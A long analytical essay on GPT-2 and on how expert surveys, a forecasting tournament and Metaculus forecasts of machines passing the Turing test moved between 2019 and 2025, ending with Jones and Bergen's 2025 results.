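Each s is a token (a word or part of a word), and p(s₂ | s₁) is the probability that s₂ follows s₁. The computer scientist Mitchell (2019), in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, gives the example of a sentence about a car that has trouble in cold weather. A good model should make "starting" a likely next word and "frisbee" a very unlikely one. In training, the program predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts all its parameters slightly to make that word more probable.

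Radford and colleagues didn't train GPT-2 specifically to translate or summarize. But some web pages quote a French sentence and then explain it in English, and a model can't predict such pages well without learning a little French. To get a translation, they showed GPT-2 several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and the French version, then a final English sentence and an equals sign. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") to the end of an article.

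Without any training on the particular task, GPT-2 beat the previous record on several tests of predicting or interpreting words:

| Task | GPT-2 | Previous record | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the missing noun in a passage from a children's book | 93.3% | 85.7% | 96% |
| Choose the missing name in such a passage | 89.1% | 82.3% | 92% |
| Predict the last word of a long passage | 63.2% | 59.2% | over 95% |
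| Work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.7% | 63.7% | over 92% |

GPT-2 did much worse at other tasks. Its summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, and it answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. Radford and colleagues called its performance without further training "far from use-able" in practice.

Most people remember the announcement for its samples. The best known began with two human-written sentences about a scientist who finds a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued for nine paragraphs in the style of a science news story, inventing a biologist called Jorge Pérez, quoting him at length and giving each unicorn four horns. Radford and colleagues picked this sample from ten attempts. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 produced something reasonable about half the time on subjects common in its training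 data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and did worse on technical ones. Its typical faults were repeating itself, changing the subject abruptly and describing impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

OpenAI at first withheld the full model and published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the company released the next two versions in May and August and the full one in November, after finding little sign of misuse. By then two students at Brown University had released their own copy. Some researchers praised OpenAI's caution, while others called it a publicity stunt.

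The staged release affects how much weight the first reactions deserve, because most people who formed an opinion of GPT-2 in February 2019 had seen only samples that OpenAI chose and a version less than a tenth the size of the full model.

### From continuing a text to holding a conversation

OpenAI didn't build GPT-2 to chat, and chatbots at the time were poor. *OpenAI's new multitalented AI writes, translates, and slanders* (2019), The Verge's report on GPT-2's announcement, said that even the most talkative could "barely keep a conversation alive".

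However, a conversation transcript is text, so a program that can continue any text can continue a transcript. If we give the model a transcript that ends with the judge's latest message and the other speaker's name, it will write what that speaker might plausibly say next. We stop it when it starts on the judge's next line, send the reply to the real judge, add the judge's answer to the transcript and run the model again. A text predictor can therefore take the Turing test without the keyword rules that ELIZA needed.

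Radford and colleagues had already tried something close to this. They gave GPT-2 a document, a series of questions and answers about it, and a new question followed by "A:". GPT-2 scored 55, compared with 89 for people, and matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 example questions. One document described the route of the Olympic torch, and the last question was whether the torch-bearers had climbed any mountains. Three of the four people who answered said yes. GPT-2 answered "Everest", which is true and fairly natural, though not quite what the question asked for. But many of its answers followed simple rules, such as replying to any "who" question with a name from the document.

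A program that predicted human replies perfectly would give each possible reply exactly as often as people do, so a judge could only guess whether a reply came from a person or the program. GPT-2 was far from perfect, but its predictions improved as OpenAI made the model bigger while keeping the same design and training data.

| Parameters | Released | Last word of a passage | Missing name |
|---|---|---|---|
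| 117 million | February 2019 | 46.0% | 83.4% |
| 345 million | May 2019 | 55.5% | 87.1% |
| 762 million | August 2019 | 60.1% | 88.0% |
| 1,542 million | November 2019 | 63.2% | 89.1% |

(OpenAI later recounted the three smaller models as 124, 355 and 774 million.)

Radford and colleagues also reported that even the largest model had not learned everything it could from its training text, which suggested that there was more to gain. But gains on the last-word test were slowing. Each doubling in size added about six percentage points between the first two models, four between the next two and three between the last two. Even if each further doubling had added three points, reaching the human score would have taken about ten more doublings, or a thousandfold increase in size. In 2019 one could reasonably have concluded from these results that larger models would clearly reach human-level prediction,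 or that getting there would be very expensive.

GPT-2 was also too unreliable to do well in a conversation. The median five-minute game in Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiments had eight messages, so the machine would have to write about four. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 had a 50% chance of writing a reasonable long passage. If each reply independently had the same chance, all four would be reasonable only 6% of the time, though this is probably too low because short replies are easier. With a 90% chance for each reply, the figure rises to 66%, so a moderate improvement in reliability could take a machine from almost always failing the short test to often getting through it.

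GPT-2 would also have struggled with the long adversarial test because it could process only 1,024 tokens at a time, or roughly 700 words. That is plenty for eight chat messages, but in a two-hour interview under the Kapor–Kurzweil rules, the model would soon have lost the beginning of the conversation. A judge could have exposed it by asking what they had talked about at the start.

An accurate predictor also doesn't necessarily sound like a person. If a transcript reads like a conversation with a chatbot, the model should continue it like a chatbot. In online discussions of GPT-2, one enthusiast suggested telling a better model that the text was the transcript of a successful Turing test. Someone else replied that it made more sense to train a model on conversations between people. Developers of later chatbots trained their models on conversations, and Jones and Bergen used a persona prompt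 to make the models they tested sound human.

### Whether readers could tell

The samples persuaded many people that GPT-2 could write like a person, but OpenAI had selected them. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch tested the model more carefully in 2019, in studies that Solaiman and colleagues include in their report. They first had GPT-2 continue a *New York Times* article 20 times at each of three sizes, and kept the three or four most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two larger models' stories credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real *Times* articles.

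Kreps and McCain then ran a test in which no person selected the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people on Mechanical Turk each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain converted the sum of the three ratings to a scale from 1 to 10. The average scores were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest model to the largest, and the difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. A score of 6.91 corresponds to about 3 out of 4 on each question, which is high for stories that nobody had checked to see if they made sense.

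Many readers noticed that the stories were incoherent. One noted that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected fake news, but no respondent wrote that the author might not be human. People had similarly taken ELIZA for a person in 1966. Nobody had told Kreps and McCain's readers to look for a machine, so the result is evidence about what people assume when they read the news, but only weak evidence about the Turing test.

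Other researchers did tell readers to look for a machine. In Ippolito and colleagues' *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), people judged 150 excerpts from the web and 150 written by a machine. Untrained workers on Mechanical Turk were right only about half the time, even with the longest excerpts, and when they were confident, they answered "human" more than 70% of the time. University students who had first reviewed examples as a group were right over 70% of the time on the longest excerpts. A little preparation and a longer text helped considerably, and judges in the long adversarial test would have both.

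The clearest measurement of GPT-2 came in 2021, when Clark, August and colleagues recruited 780 people to judge five passages each for *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. Half the passages came from people and half from either GPT-2 or its successor GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. Each passage was a story, a local news item or a recipe of a little over 100 words.

| Machine | Type of text | Correct verdicts | Machine passages taken for human |
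|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Stories | 62% | 44% |
| GPT-2 | News | 57% | 53% |
| GPT-2 | Recipes | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-3 | Stories | 48% | 64% |
| GPT-3 | News | 51% | 63% |
| GPT-3 | Recipes | 50% | 66% |

Overall, readers judged correctly 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, the latter no better than chance. They took GPT-2's passages for human about 52% of the time, compared with roughly 68% for passages written by people. If the readers had been judges in a conversation, GPT-2 would have easily exceeded Turing's 30% but still fallen short of real people, much like the machines in Jones and Bergen's early two-player games.

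But Turing's judges can ask questions, which readers of a finished passage can't do. Kurzweil had exposed Eugene Goostman with just a question about marbles. Clark and colleagues also found that their readers looked mostly at spelling, grammar and style, which GPT-3 handled well. Some expected a machine to make grammatical mistakes. Showing readers examples beforehand raised their accuracy in telling GPT-3's text from human writing only to 55%. *Real or Fake Text?* (2022) cites a later study by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky in which people rated GPT-3's text as more human-like than human writing.

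These results would have been a good reason to expect machines to pass the short test soon, but nobody had them in 2019. People then had Kreps and McCain's credibility scores, Ippolito and colleagues' mixed results, and their own impressions.

### What the critics said

In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, the writer Sarah Constantin (2019) thought these impressions depended mainly on how closely people read. GPT-2's samples all looked normal when she skimmed them. When she concentrated, she found errors such as a morning mist that clears as day turns to dusk, a brain sample that comes from a chest, and unicorns descended from humans and unicorns. A few of her acquaintances couldn't find anything wrong even when she asked them to look. She concluded that OpenAI had passed the Turing test against "humans on autopilot".

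An ordinary judge in the short test may be close to autopilot, but a judge in the Kapor–Kurzweil wager has every reason to concentrate.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had a more basic objection. He thought GPT-2 did not understand what it wrote. His 2020 article in The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, called its fluency a major advance. It wrote grammatical sentences, stayed on topic and handled typing errors, all without programmed rules of grammar. But when he wrote that he had put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When he wrote that he had put one cookie on each of four plates, it gave the total as 24. It scored about 20.6% on a set of test questions he presented in December 2019.

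Some of Marcus's examples were weaker evidence against GPT-2. He counted it as a failure when GPT-2 completed "I grew up in Cleveland. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". But a person from Cleveland who mentions speaking a language fluently may well mean Spanish, since most people would already assume they speak English. The trophy problem is much stronger evidence, because almost any adult would get it right and a judge could easily pose it.

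Marcus concluded that predicting words could produce fluent text but "not hold a real conversation". He suspected that any long, coherent conversation with GPT-2 had been doctored. *The Economist* had published an interview with GPT-2 in December 2019, leaving out four answers that were less coherent or less funny for each one it printed. Marcus compared people's excitement to their reaction to ELIZA, and said GPT-2 understood human relationships no better than ELIZA and just had a larger database.

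Mitchell raised a similar doubt about GPT-2's record on ambiguous pronouns. The test uses puzzles like Terry Winograd's about the councilmen. In Mitchell's example, lions eat zebras "because they are predators". GPT-2 calculates the probability of the sentence with "the lions" in place of "they", then with "the zebras", and picks the likelier version. But it can get this right just because "lions" and "predators" often appear near each other. When researchers at the Allen Institute for AI removed clues of this kind, GPT-2's score fell from about 70% to 51%, which is what guessing would give.

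Mitchell argued that people use mental models of the world to understand language, and that GPT-2 had none. When she tried one version, it generated a statement that boiling water turns into iced water. Although she thought simple chatbots had passed versions of the Turing test many times, she considered open-ended conversation "far beyond the capabilities of current A.I."

She also explained how she might be wrong. Speech recognition had become very accurate through statistics, without any understanding of what people were saying. She acknowledged that conversation might likewise need only more layers and more and better data, but wrote that she would bet against it.

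Later models overcame most of the practical objections. Given a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right in OpenAI's tests, along with 80% of three-digit ones and about 25% of four-digit ones. It hadn't fully mastered addition, but it had gone well beyond counting trophies. Models since then have solved Winograd's puzzles with the clues removed. The claim that word prediction couldn't support a real conversation held up worst of all. Jones and Bergen's judges had such conversations with language models in 2025 and often took them for people.

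Mitchell's bet is harder to settle. Later chatbots were much larger than GPT-2 and trained on much more data, as she had described. But their developers also trained them on example conversations and people's ratings of their replies, so their abilities didn't come from predicting web pages alone. People still disagree about whether these models understand anything, but the Turing test doesn't depend on the answer.

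### What people expected next

For *The Next Word*, a *New Yorker* article published in October 2019, Seabrook (2019) asked several researchers what they thought of GPT-2. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, told him that a piece of writing had until then been like a certificate that a human was involved, and "now it is no longer a certificate". Others were less impressed. The psychologist Steven Pinker called GPT-2's prose "superficially plausible gobbledygook", and the computer scientist Kristian Hammond called it a very sophisticated card trick.

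Seabrook then had GPT-2 continue a passage from Pinker's critical reply and asked people to find where the machine's text began. Almost everyone failed, including Amodei. This is poor evidence, because the passage had only six sentences, and somebody guessing between the five gaps would have failed four times out of five.

The one person who passed was David Ferrucci, who had led development of Watson, the IBM program that won *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He didn't think this kind of machine learning would ever achieve understanding, and was betting on combining machine learning with programmed knowledge.

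Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was much more hopeful. He said that a system that predicted the next word well enough ought to understand, and that researchers couldn't rule out reaching understanding once a network was as big as the brain. Seabrook added that at the current rate of growth, networks could match the brain's raw processing capacity in five years. Mitchell put the brain at about 100 trillion connections, some 67,000 times GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters. Seabrook reported that the available computing power was growing tenfold each year. At that rate, a 67,000-fold increase takes about 4.8 years, close to the five-year estimate.

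That gives a date of 2024, but like Kurzweil's and Gray's calculations in 1999, it covers only the hardware. For the date to hold, networks would also have had to grow as fast as the computing power available to train them, and one connection in the brain may not be equivalent to one parameter.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, also argued in 2019 that GPT-2 was a step towards general intelligence, because he saw intelligence as largely a matter of prediction. He didn't think it was very capable yet. In a passage quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *By far, the greatest danger of Artificial Intelligence is that people conclude*, he put the best AI of the day about level with "a brain running at 5% capacity".

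Not everyone who thought about timelines brought their dates forward. One commenter on Constantin's essay wrote that general machine intelligence might take 75 years if scaling up statistical methods were enough. The commenter now leaned towards thinking it wouldn't be, which pushed the date later still. Another said that GPT-2 had captured literary style, which earlier programs hadn't, but that nobody should have expected it to find deeper structure.

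The best case for calling GPT-2 a turning point is that OpenAI made it mostly by enlarging GPT. After latkes (2019) posted *Better Language Models and Their Implications* on the discussion site MetaFilter on the evening of the announcement, one reader found it "somewhat depressing" that there was no big new idea. Gray had thought in 1999 that machines would need radically new ideas. If bigger models and more data could solve a large part of the problem instead, then some of the remaining work was what Armstrong and Sotala call grind. A person who accepted this in 2019 had a good reason to expect a machine to pass the Turing test sooner, and to be more confident about the date.

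People disagreed about whether to accept it, and their positions often matched what they already believed. Sutskever worked at a company that had built GPT-2 to see what scale would do. Marcus had argued for years that minds need built-in structure, and he took GPT-2's failures as a sign that researchers should invest in other approaches. Some of the optimism predated GPT-2. Marcus quotes a 2015 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told *The Guardian* that representing thoughts as lists of numbers would help machines master natural conversation.

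All these statements were made before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and nearly all before GPT-3, so they are better evidence than later memories. Someone who now remembers the unicorn story as the moment they realised what was coming may be right, but they know what happened next and may have forgotten how unsure they were. Several well-known researchers announced a change of mind only in 2022 or 2023. The most convincing evidence would be from someone who wrote down a forecast before February 2019 and revised it soon afterwards, giving GPT-2 as the reason. Amodei, Sutskever, Alexander, Marcus and Mitchell all had strong opinions about GPT-2, but none of them gave a date for passing the Turing test in these statements.

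## Did forecasts move in 2019? The surveys and forecasting sites

Baobao Zhang and colleagues repeated much of Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey in the autumn of 2019. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress*, is the closest thing to a test of whether researchers as a group changed their forecasts after GPT-2. Researchers gave almost exactly the same date for HLMI as they had in 2016, and the large change in forecasts came in 2023.

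### The same question seven months after GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the two conferences that Grace and colleagues had used. About a fifth replied, and 296 gave usable forecasts. The main round ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019, when OpenAI had released every version of GPT-2 except the largest. A technical error had left out some questions, so part of the sample answered a corrected version in March 2020, before GPT-3 was released.

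The combined 50% date for HLMI was 2060. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, as Grace and colleagues had done, but took the median of each of the curve's two parameters instead of averaging the curves. This reduces the influence of extreme answers. Applied to the 2016 answers, the same method gives 2058 instead of the published 2061, so the date moved two years later, which could easily be chance. Researchers' combined chance of HLMI by 2030 also fell slightly, from 7% in 2016 to 5% in 2019.

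The 2019 question also set an easier target. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, whereas in 2016 they had to do every task better and more cheaply. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey, raising the threshold from 90% of tasks to 99% doubled the expected wait, so the easier target should have produced an earlier date. Either researchers had become a little more pessimistic, or they paid little attention to the definition.

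Zhang and colleagues also went back to the 2016 respondents and gave them the original definition. They could match 49 people's answers from both years. The group's combined date moved later, from 2062 to 2076. We would expect an earlier date if GPT-2 had made them more optimistic.

That 14-year delay could still be chance, and it depended on how the survey asked the question. Among the 22 people who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, the average estimated chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 42% to 25%. The 27 who were given probabilities and asked for years hardly changed their forecasts. Their median wait fell from 47 years to 40, which moves the date from 2063 to 2059. With so few people, the survey could also have failed to detect a real shift of several years in either direction.

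### The language tasks one by one

Neither survey asked about the Turing test. The narrower milestones are a better guide to whether forecasts for it changed than HLMI, which includes physical work. Zhang and colleagues reported that forecasts for 13 of the 18 milestones in both surveys had moved earlier. The most striking change was for a machine writing a *New York Times* best-seller, which moved from 2059 to 2034.

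Forecasts for individual language tasks changed much less consistently. The table gives the median 50% dates of respondents who estimated years directly, so the 2016 dates differ slightly from the combined dates that Grace and colleagues published. The last column comes from a 2022 AI Impacts survey, as reported in Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

| Task | Asked in 2016 | Asked in 2019 | Asked in 2022 |
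|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2024 | 2027 |
| Handle telephone banking as well as human operators | 2022 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades | 2023 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | 2024 | 2027 |
| Read a text aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 2022 | 2027 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game to a novice | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 |
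| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2046 | 2034 | 2032 |

Between 2016 and 2019, forecasts for the two speech tasks moved earlier, but GPT-2 doesn't handle sound. Forecasts for translation and explaining game moves barely changed. The forecast date for telephone banking, the closest of these tasks to the Turing test, was five years later in the 2019 survey. The date for the essay was six years later, though the task had changed from a high-school essay to ten pages for a college class. The best-seller was the only written task with a much earlier forecast, and its median moved by 12 years rather than 25.

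These medians moved to an earlier date for only seven of the 18 milestones. The published count of 13 is higher because it also includes people who estimated probabilities for fixed years, and their answers changed a lot. Their median estimate of the chance that machines would handle telephone banking within ten years rose from 40% in 2016 to 90% in 2019, and the chance for the history essay rose from 25% to 85%.

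The surveys asked about different time horizons. Ten years was the shortest option in 2016, when people gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but the longest in 2019, when the options were 1, 5 and 10 years. Someone who vaguely expects a task to get easier, and wants three rising numbers, will probably give the shortest option a low number and the longest a high one. Some of the apparent optimism may therefore come from the change in options.

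Another change in the wording would tend to make the 2019 forecasts later. The 2016 survey asked when a well-funded laboratory could achieve each milestone if it tried. The 2019 survey asked when somebody would have achieved it and made it public, which can only happen later. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the forecast for a milestone moved earlier despite this harder condition, that is good evidence of a real change, while a forecast that moved later may not have changed at all. The best-seller forecast moved earlier, but only 15 people estimated the year in 2016 and 17 in 2019. The difference was not statistically significant for that milestone or any other language task.

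If researchers did become more optimistic about machine writing, GPT-2 was only one possible reason. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the best-seller forecast may reflect progress with transformers, the type of neural network GPT-2 uses, but they cite BERT, a language model Google published in October 2018, as their example. The two surveys were more than three years apart, and GPT-2 was public for only the last seven months of that period.

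Researchers who expected the milestones early weren't noticeably more likely to expect HLMI early, so the steady forecast date for HLMI is rather weak evidence about forecasts for the Turing test.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in the summer of 2022, using the same wording and again surveying authors from the same two conferences. About 740 people answered, 45 of whom had also taken part in 2016. GPT-3 had been out for two years, and ChatGPT came out a few months later. The next round was in 2023. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND from early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey of experts.

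| Asked in | 50% date for HLMI | Years ahead | 50% date for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 | – |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

The HLMI date stayed within a year or so of 2060 for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The date for full automation had been getting later, but in 2023 it moved 48 years earlier. The two rounds reached mostly different people, which could explain a shift of a few years but is less likely to explain such large shifts in the same direction on both questions.

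The two questions still gave dates 69 years apart, so concluding that researchers became more optimistic is safer than treating 2047 as the date they expected.

The 2022 milestone answers are another reason for caution. Alexander calculated how far each date had moved since 2016 and found a median delay of three years. If respondents had given the same waits as in 2016, the delay would have been six years. The actual delay was half that, so some respondents may have been choosing a wait that sounded reasonable for a hard problem rather than tracking progress.

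Respondents also missed things that had already happened. The survey asked when a program would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, and the median answer was 2027, though Alexander's three judges agreed that the program Pluribus had reached that standard in 2019. Alexander allows that asking about something already achieved may have confused people. But respondents predicted similarly long waits for tasks that ChatGPT could do three months later, so confusion can't be the whole explanation.

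Many of these researchers worked on vision or robots and may have given GPT-2 little thought, so an unchanged forecast in 2019 doesn't mean they had considered it and found it unimpressive.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war. Participants worked in teams, shared their arguments and could revise their answers. The institute rewarded accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

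People often cite the tournament for two Turing test dates. Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, reported that superforecasters expected a machine to pass in 2060 and domain experts in 2045. But the tournament didn't ask about the Turing test alone. The institute and Rose Hadshar give the full question, which asks when a single system will be able to do all of the following:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test
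- answer questions well across many fields of expertise
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play

The superforecasters' median date for this system was 2060, and the domain experts' was 2046. Between 32 and 34 superforecasters answered, but only nine domain experts did. Both groups were very unsure, with 90% ranges of 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters and 2029 to 2100 for the domain experts.

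A system that can do all four tasks can pass the Turing test, so a consistent forecaster can't expect the test to be passed later than the whole set. The medians are therefore upper limits on the dates the two groups expected for the long adversarial test. How much earlier their dates for that test would have been depends on which task they thought was hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* considers a similar set of four tasks on a forecasting site and argues that the Turing test is the hardest, because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the machine fail. If the tournament's forecasters agreed, their Turing test dates would have been close to 2060 and 2046.

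The superforecasters thought the four tasks were much easier than replacing human workers. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance that AI would be able to fully substitute for human labour, or transform the economy as much, by 2070. More superforecasters answered that survey than the tournament question, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap between the forecasts.

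The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. More than three years after GPT-2, a group with an excellent forecasting record still thought such a system was probably decades away. There was no earlier round to compare with, so we can't tell from the tournament whether anyone's forecast had changed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten that many of the others suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He hadn't noticed any experts with much knowledge of machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

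At least one team used GPT-2 as evidence. In its summary, the team argued that a machine might meet the Turing test requirement within ten years if language models kept improving as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and as people expected them to with GPT-4.

### What Metaculus recorded

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus can revise their predictions at any time, and the site combines them into a running community forecast. That forecast could have shown the effect of GPT-2 week by week, but the best-known Turing test questions opened too late.

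One Metaculus question certainly predates GPT-2. *Will an AI successfully masquerade as human for 20 questions by 2017?* drew 177 forecasters, who gave this a 35% chance of happening, and it resolved as "No". That was a high forecast when the best chatbots still relied largely on prepared replies, so at least some of the site's users were already optimistic about short tests.

Another question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* on Metaculus, takes its name from the Loebner contest's unclaimed prize for a text-only pass. The forecast stood at 60% in December 2024, with 791 forecasters. That was two years after ChatGPT's release, so the figure doesn't show what forecasters expected in 2018 or 2019.

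The most useful record comes from a question about when the first "weakly general" AI would arrive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the system must pass a Turing test, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT, resolve ambiguous pronouns and play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Because the system must meet all four requirements, the forecasts, like the tournament dates, are upper limits on when a machine would pass a Turing test.

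| When | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 or 2055 |
| After GPT-3, 2020 | 2033 |
| February 2021 | 2036 |
| Around the first half of 2022 | 2042 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 |
| Mid-2023 | 2026 |

The two slightly different figures for early 2020 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* and from Alexander's account. GPT-2 may have brought these enthusiasts' dates forward, but a year after its release they still thought the system was at least thirty years away by either figure.

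GPT-3 seems to have had a much larger effect, cutting about twenty years from the forecast. Users then added many of those years back, for what Alexander calls "approximately no reason". The second big fall came around April 2022. Users mostly attributed it to PaLM, a Google language model similar to GPT-3 but trained with much more computing power. The following month DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. According to Alexander, neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 changed the forecast much after that.

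The reasons users gave for changing their forecasts in 2022 resemble the best argument for treating GPT-2 as a turning point. One wrote that the need for theoretical breakthroughs no longer held Google back, because it could improve its models simply by adding hardware. Another said that GPT-3 had suggested a rule linking model size to performance and that the new results confirmed it. Some readers had drawn the same lesson from GPT-2 in 2019, but the Metaculus forecast moved decisively only after researchers repeated the result at a much larger scale.

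The respondents on Metaculus also changed. The Decoder reports that the number of people forecasting on this question grew from about 20 to 747, so newcomers may account for some of the early movement in the forecast.

Two later questions address the long adversarial test more directly. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Matthew Barnett (2020) asked whether a machine would pass under the Kapor–Kurzweil rules. The question opened on 3 May 2020, and the forecast probability was 85% in October 2025. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) opened on 19 July 2022. Its median forecast was 4 December 2028 in February 2025 and 10 May 2029 in October 2025.

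The second October forecast implies a 50% to 75% chance that a machine will pass by the end of 2029, well below the 85% for the wager. Perhaps forecasters thought the wager's rules were easier, or perhaps the 525 people who forecast the wager were more optimistic than the 175 who answered the other question.

Another Metaculus question shows that some forecasts are worth little. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) attracted five forecasters, whose median was July 2031, although the contest had already ended in 2019.

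### Well-known researchers who changed their minds

The most famous changes of mind also came long after GPT-2. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. That July, Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could be a few years or decades away.

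In June 2022 Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, described in *The Economist* how GPT-3 gave confident answers to absurd questions without pointing out that they were absurd. About a year later he said in an interview that he had always thought machines that could rival human intelligence were too far off to worry about, and that recent systems had shaken that belief.

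All three spoke within about eight months of ChatGPT's release. They may have changed their minds well before they said so in public, but Hofstadter's article makes it hard to believe that GPT-2 had already changed his in 2019. None of the three gave a date for the Turing test.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy left a better record, because she wrote down a forecast and later revised it. In 2020 she estimated when somebody could afford to train a program with as much computing power as the human brain, and her median date for transformative AI was 2052. In 2022 she changed it to 2040. By Alexander's count, about one and a half of her four reasons were that GPT models were more impressive than she had expected. The others included a lower bar for what counted as transformative and a corrected estimate of the price of computing. Her first forecast came after GPT-2, so we can't use the revision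 to measure GPT-2's effect.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 or ChatGPT?

Machine-learning researchers' forecast for HLMI stayed at about 2060 in both the 2019 survey, seven months after GPT-2, and the 2022 survey, two years after GPT-3. It moved only in the survey after ChatGPT, which suggests that ChatGPT, or something else around the same time, caused the change.

Also in that interval, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Hinton and Bengio gave their warnings in the following months. A researcher might have changed a forecast because of ChatGPT, because GPT-4 was so much better, or because two of the most respected people in the field had changed theirs. Only another survey in, say, January 2023 could have begun to separate these causes.

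Metaculus users had reacted earlier, first to GPT-3 and then to PaLM, and they learned little new from ChatGPT. They had chosen to follow AI forecasts closely and could change an answer on the day a paper came out. A conference author who worked on robot arms might not have thought about the question until colleagues were using ChatGPT.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, observed that people often revise their forecasts because they have rethought the arguments, and that dramatic events prompt them to do so. He had left his own Metaculus forecast unchanged for two years before returning to it in the spring of 2022. So even a sudden fall right after an announcement doesn't prove that the announcement contained the decisive evidence.

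The surveys also can't rule out that GPT-2 changed forecasts later. OpenAI built GPT-3 largely by enlarging GPT-2, and trained ChatGPT from a descendant of GPT-3. Someone who changed a forecast in 2023 because each model had been so much better than the last was relying partly on GPT-2, as the tournament team had in 2022. In 2019 that person could have compared only GPT and GPT-2, and could reasonably have waited to see whether the next model improved as much.

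## How the forecasts compare with what happened

A language model passed the short test in 2025, about 25 years after the date in Turing's 1950 forecast. Nobody has yet announced that a machine has passed the long adversarial test, so several of the best-known forecasts are still unresolved.

### The five-minute games

In March 2025, Jones and Bergen released the results that settled the short test, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final paper in May 2026. They ran the experiment once with 126 students at their university, UC San Diego, and once with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

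*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Jones and Bergen ran their test. They randomly assigned people to be judges or human witnesses. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for five minutes, then decided which one was human, rated their confidence and explained their choice. Jones and Bergen had registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a flattering analysis after seeing the answers.

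They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. In some games they told the model little more than that it was taking part in a Turing test, and in others they added the persona prompt for a slangy, introverted young person. ELIZA and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, served as baselines. The table also includes a later experiment with fifteen-minute games.

| Machine | Persona prompt | Length of game | How often judges chose it as the human |
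|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

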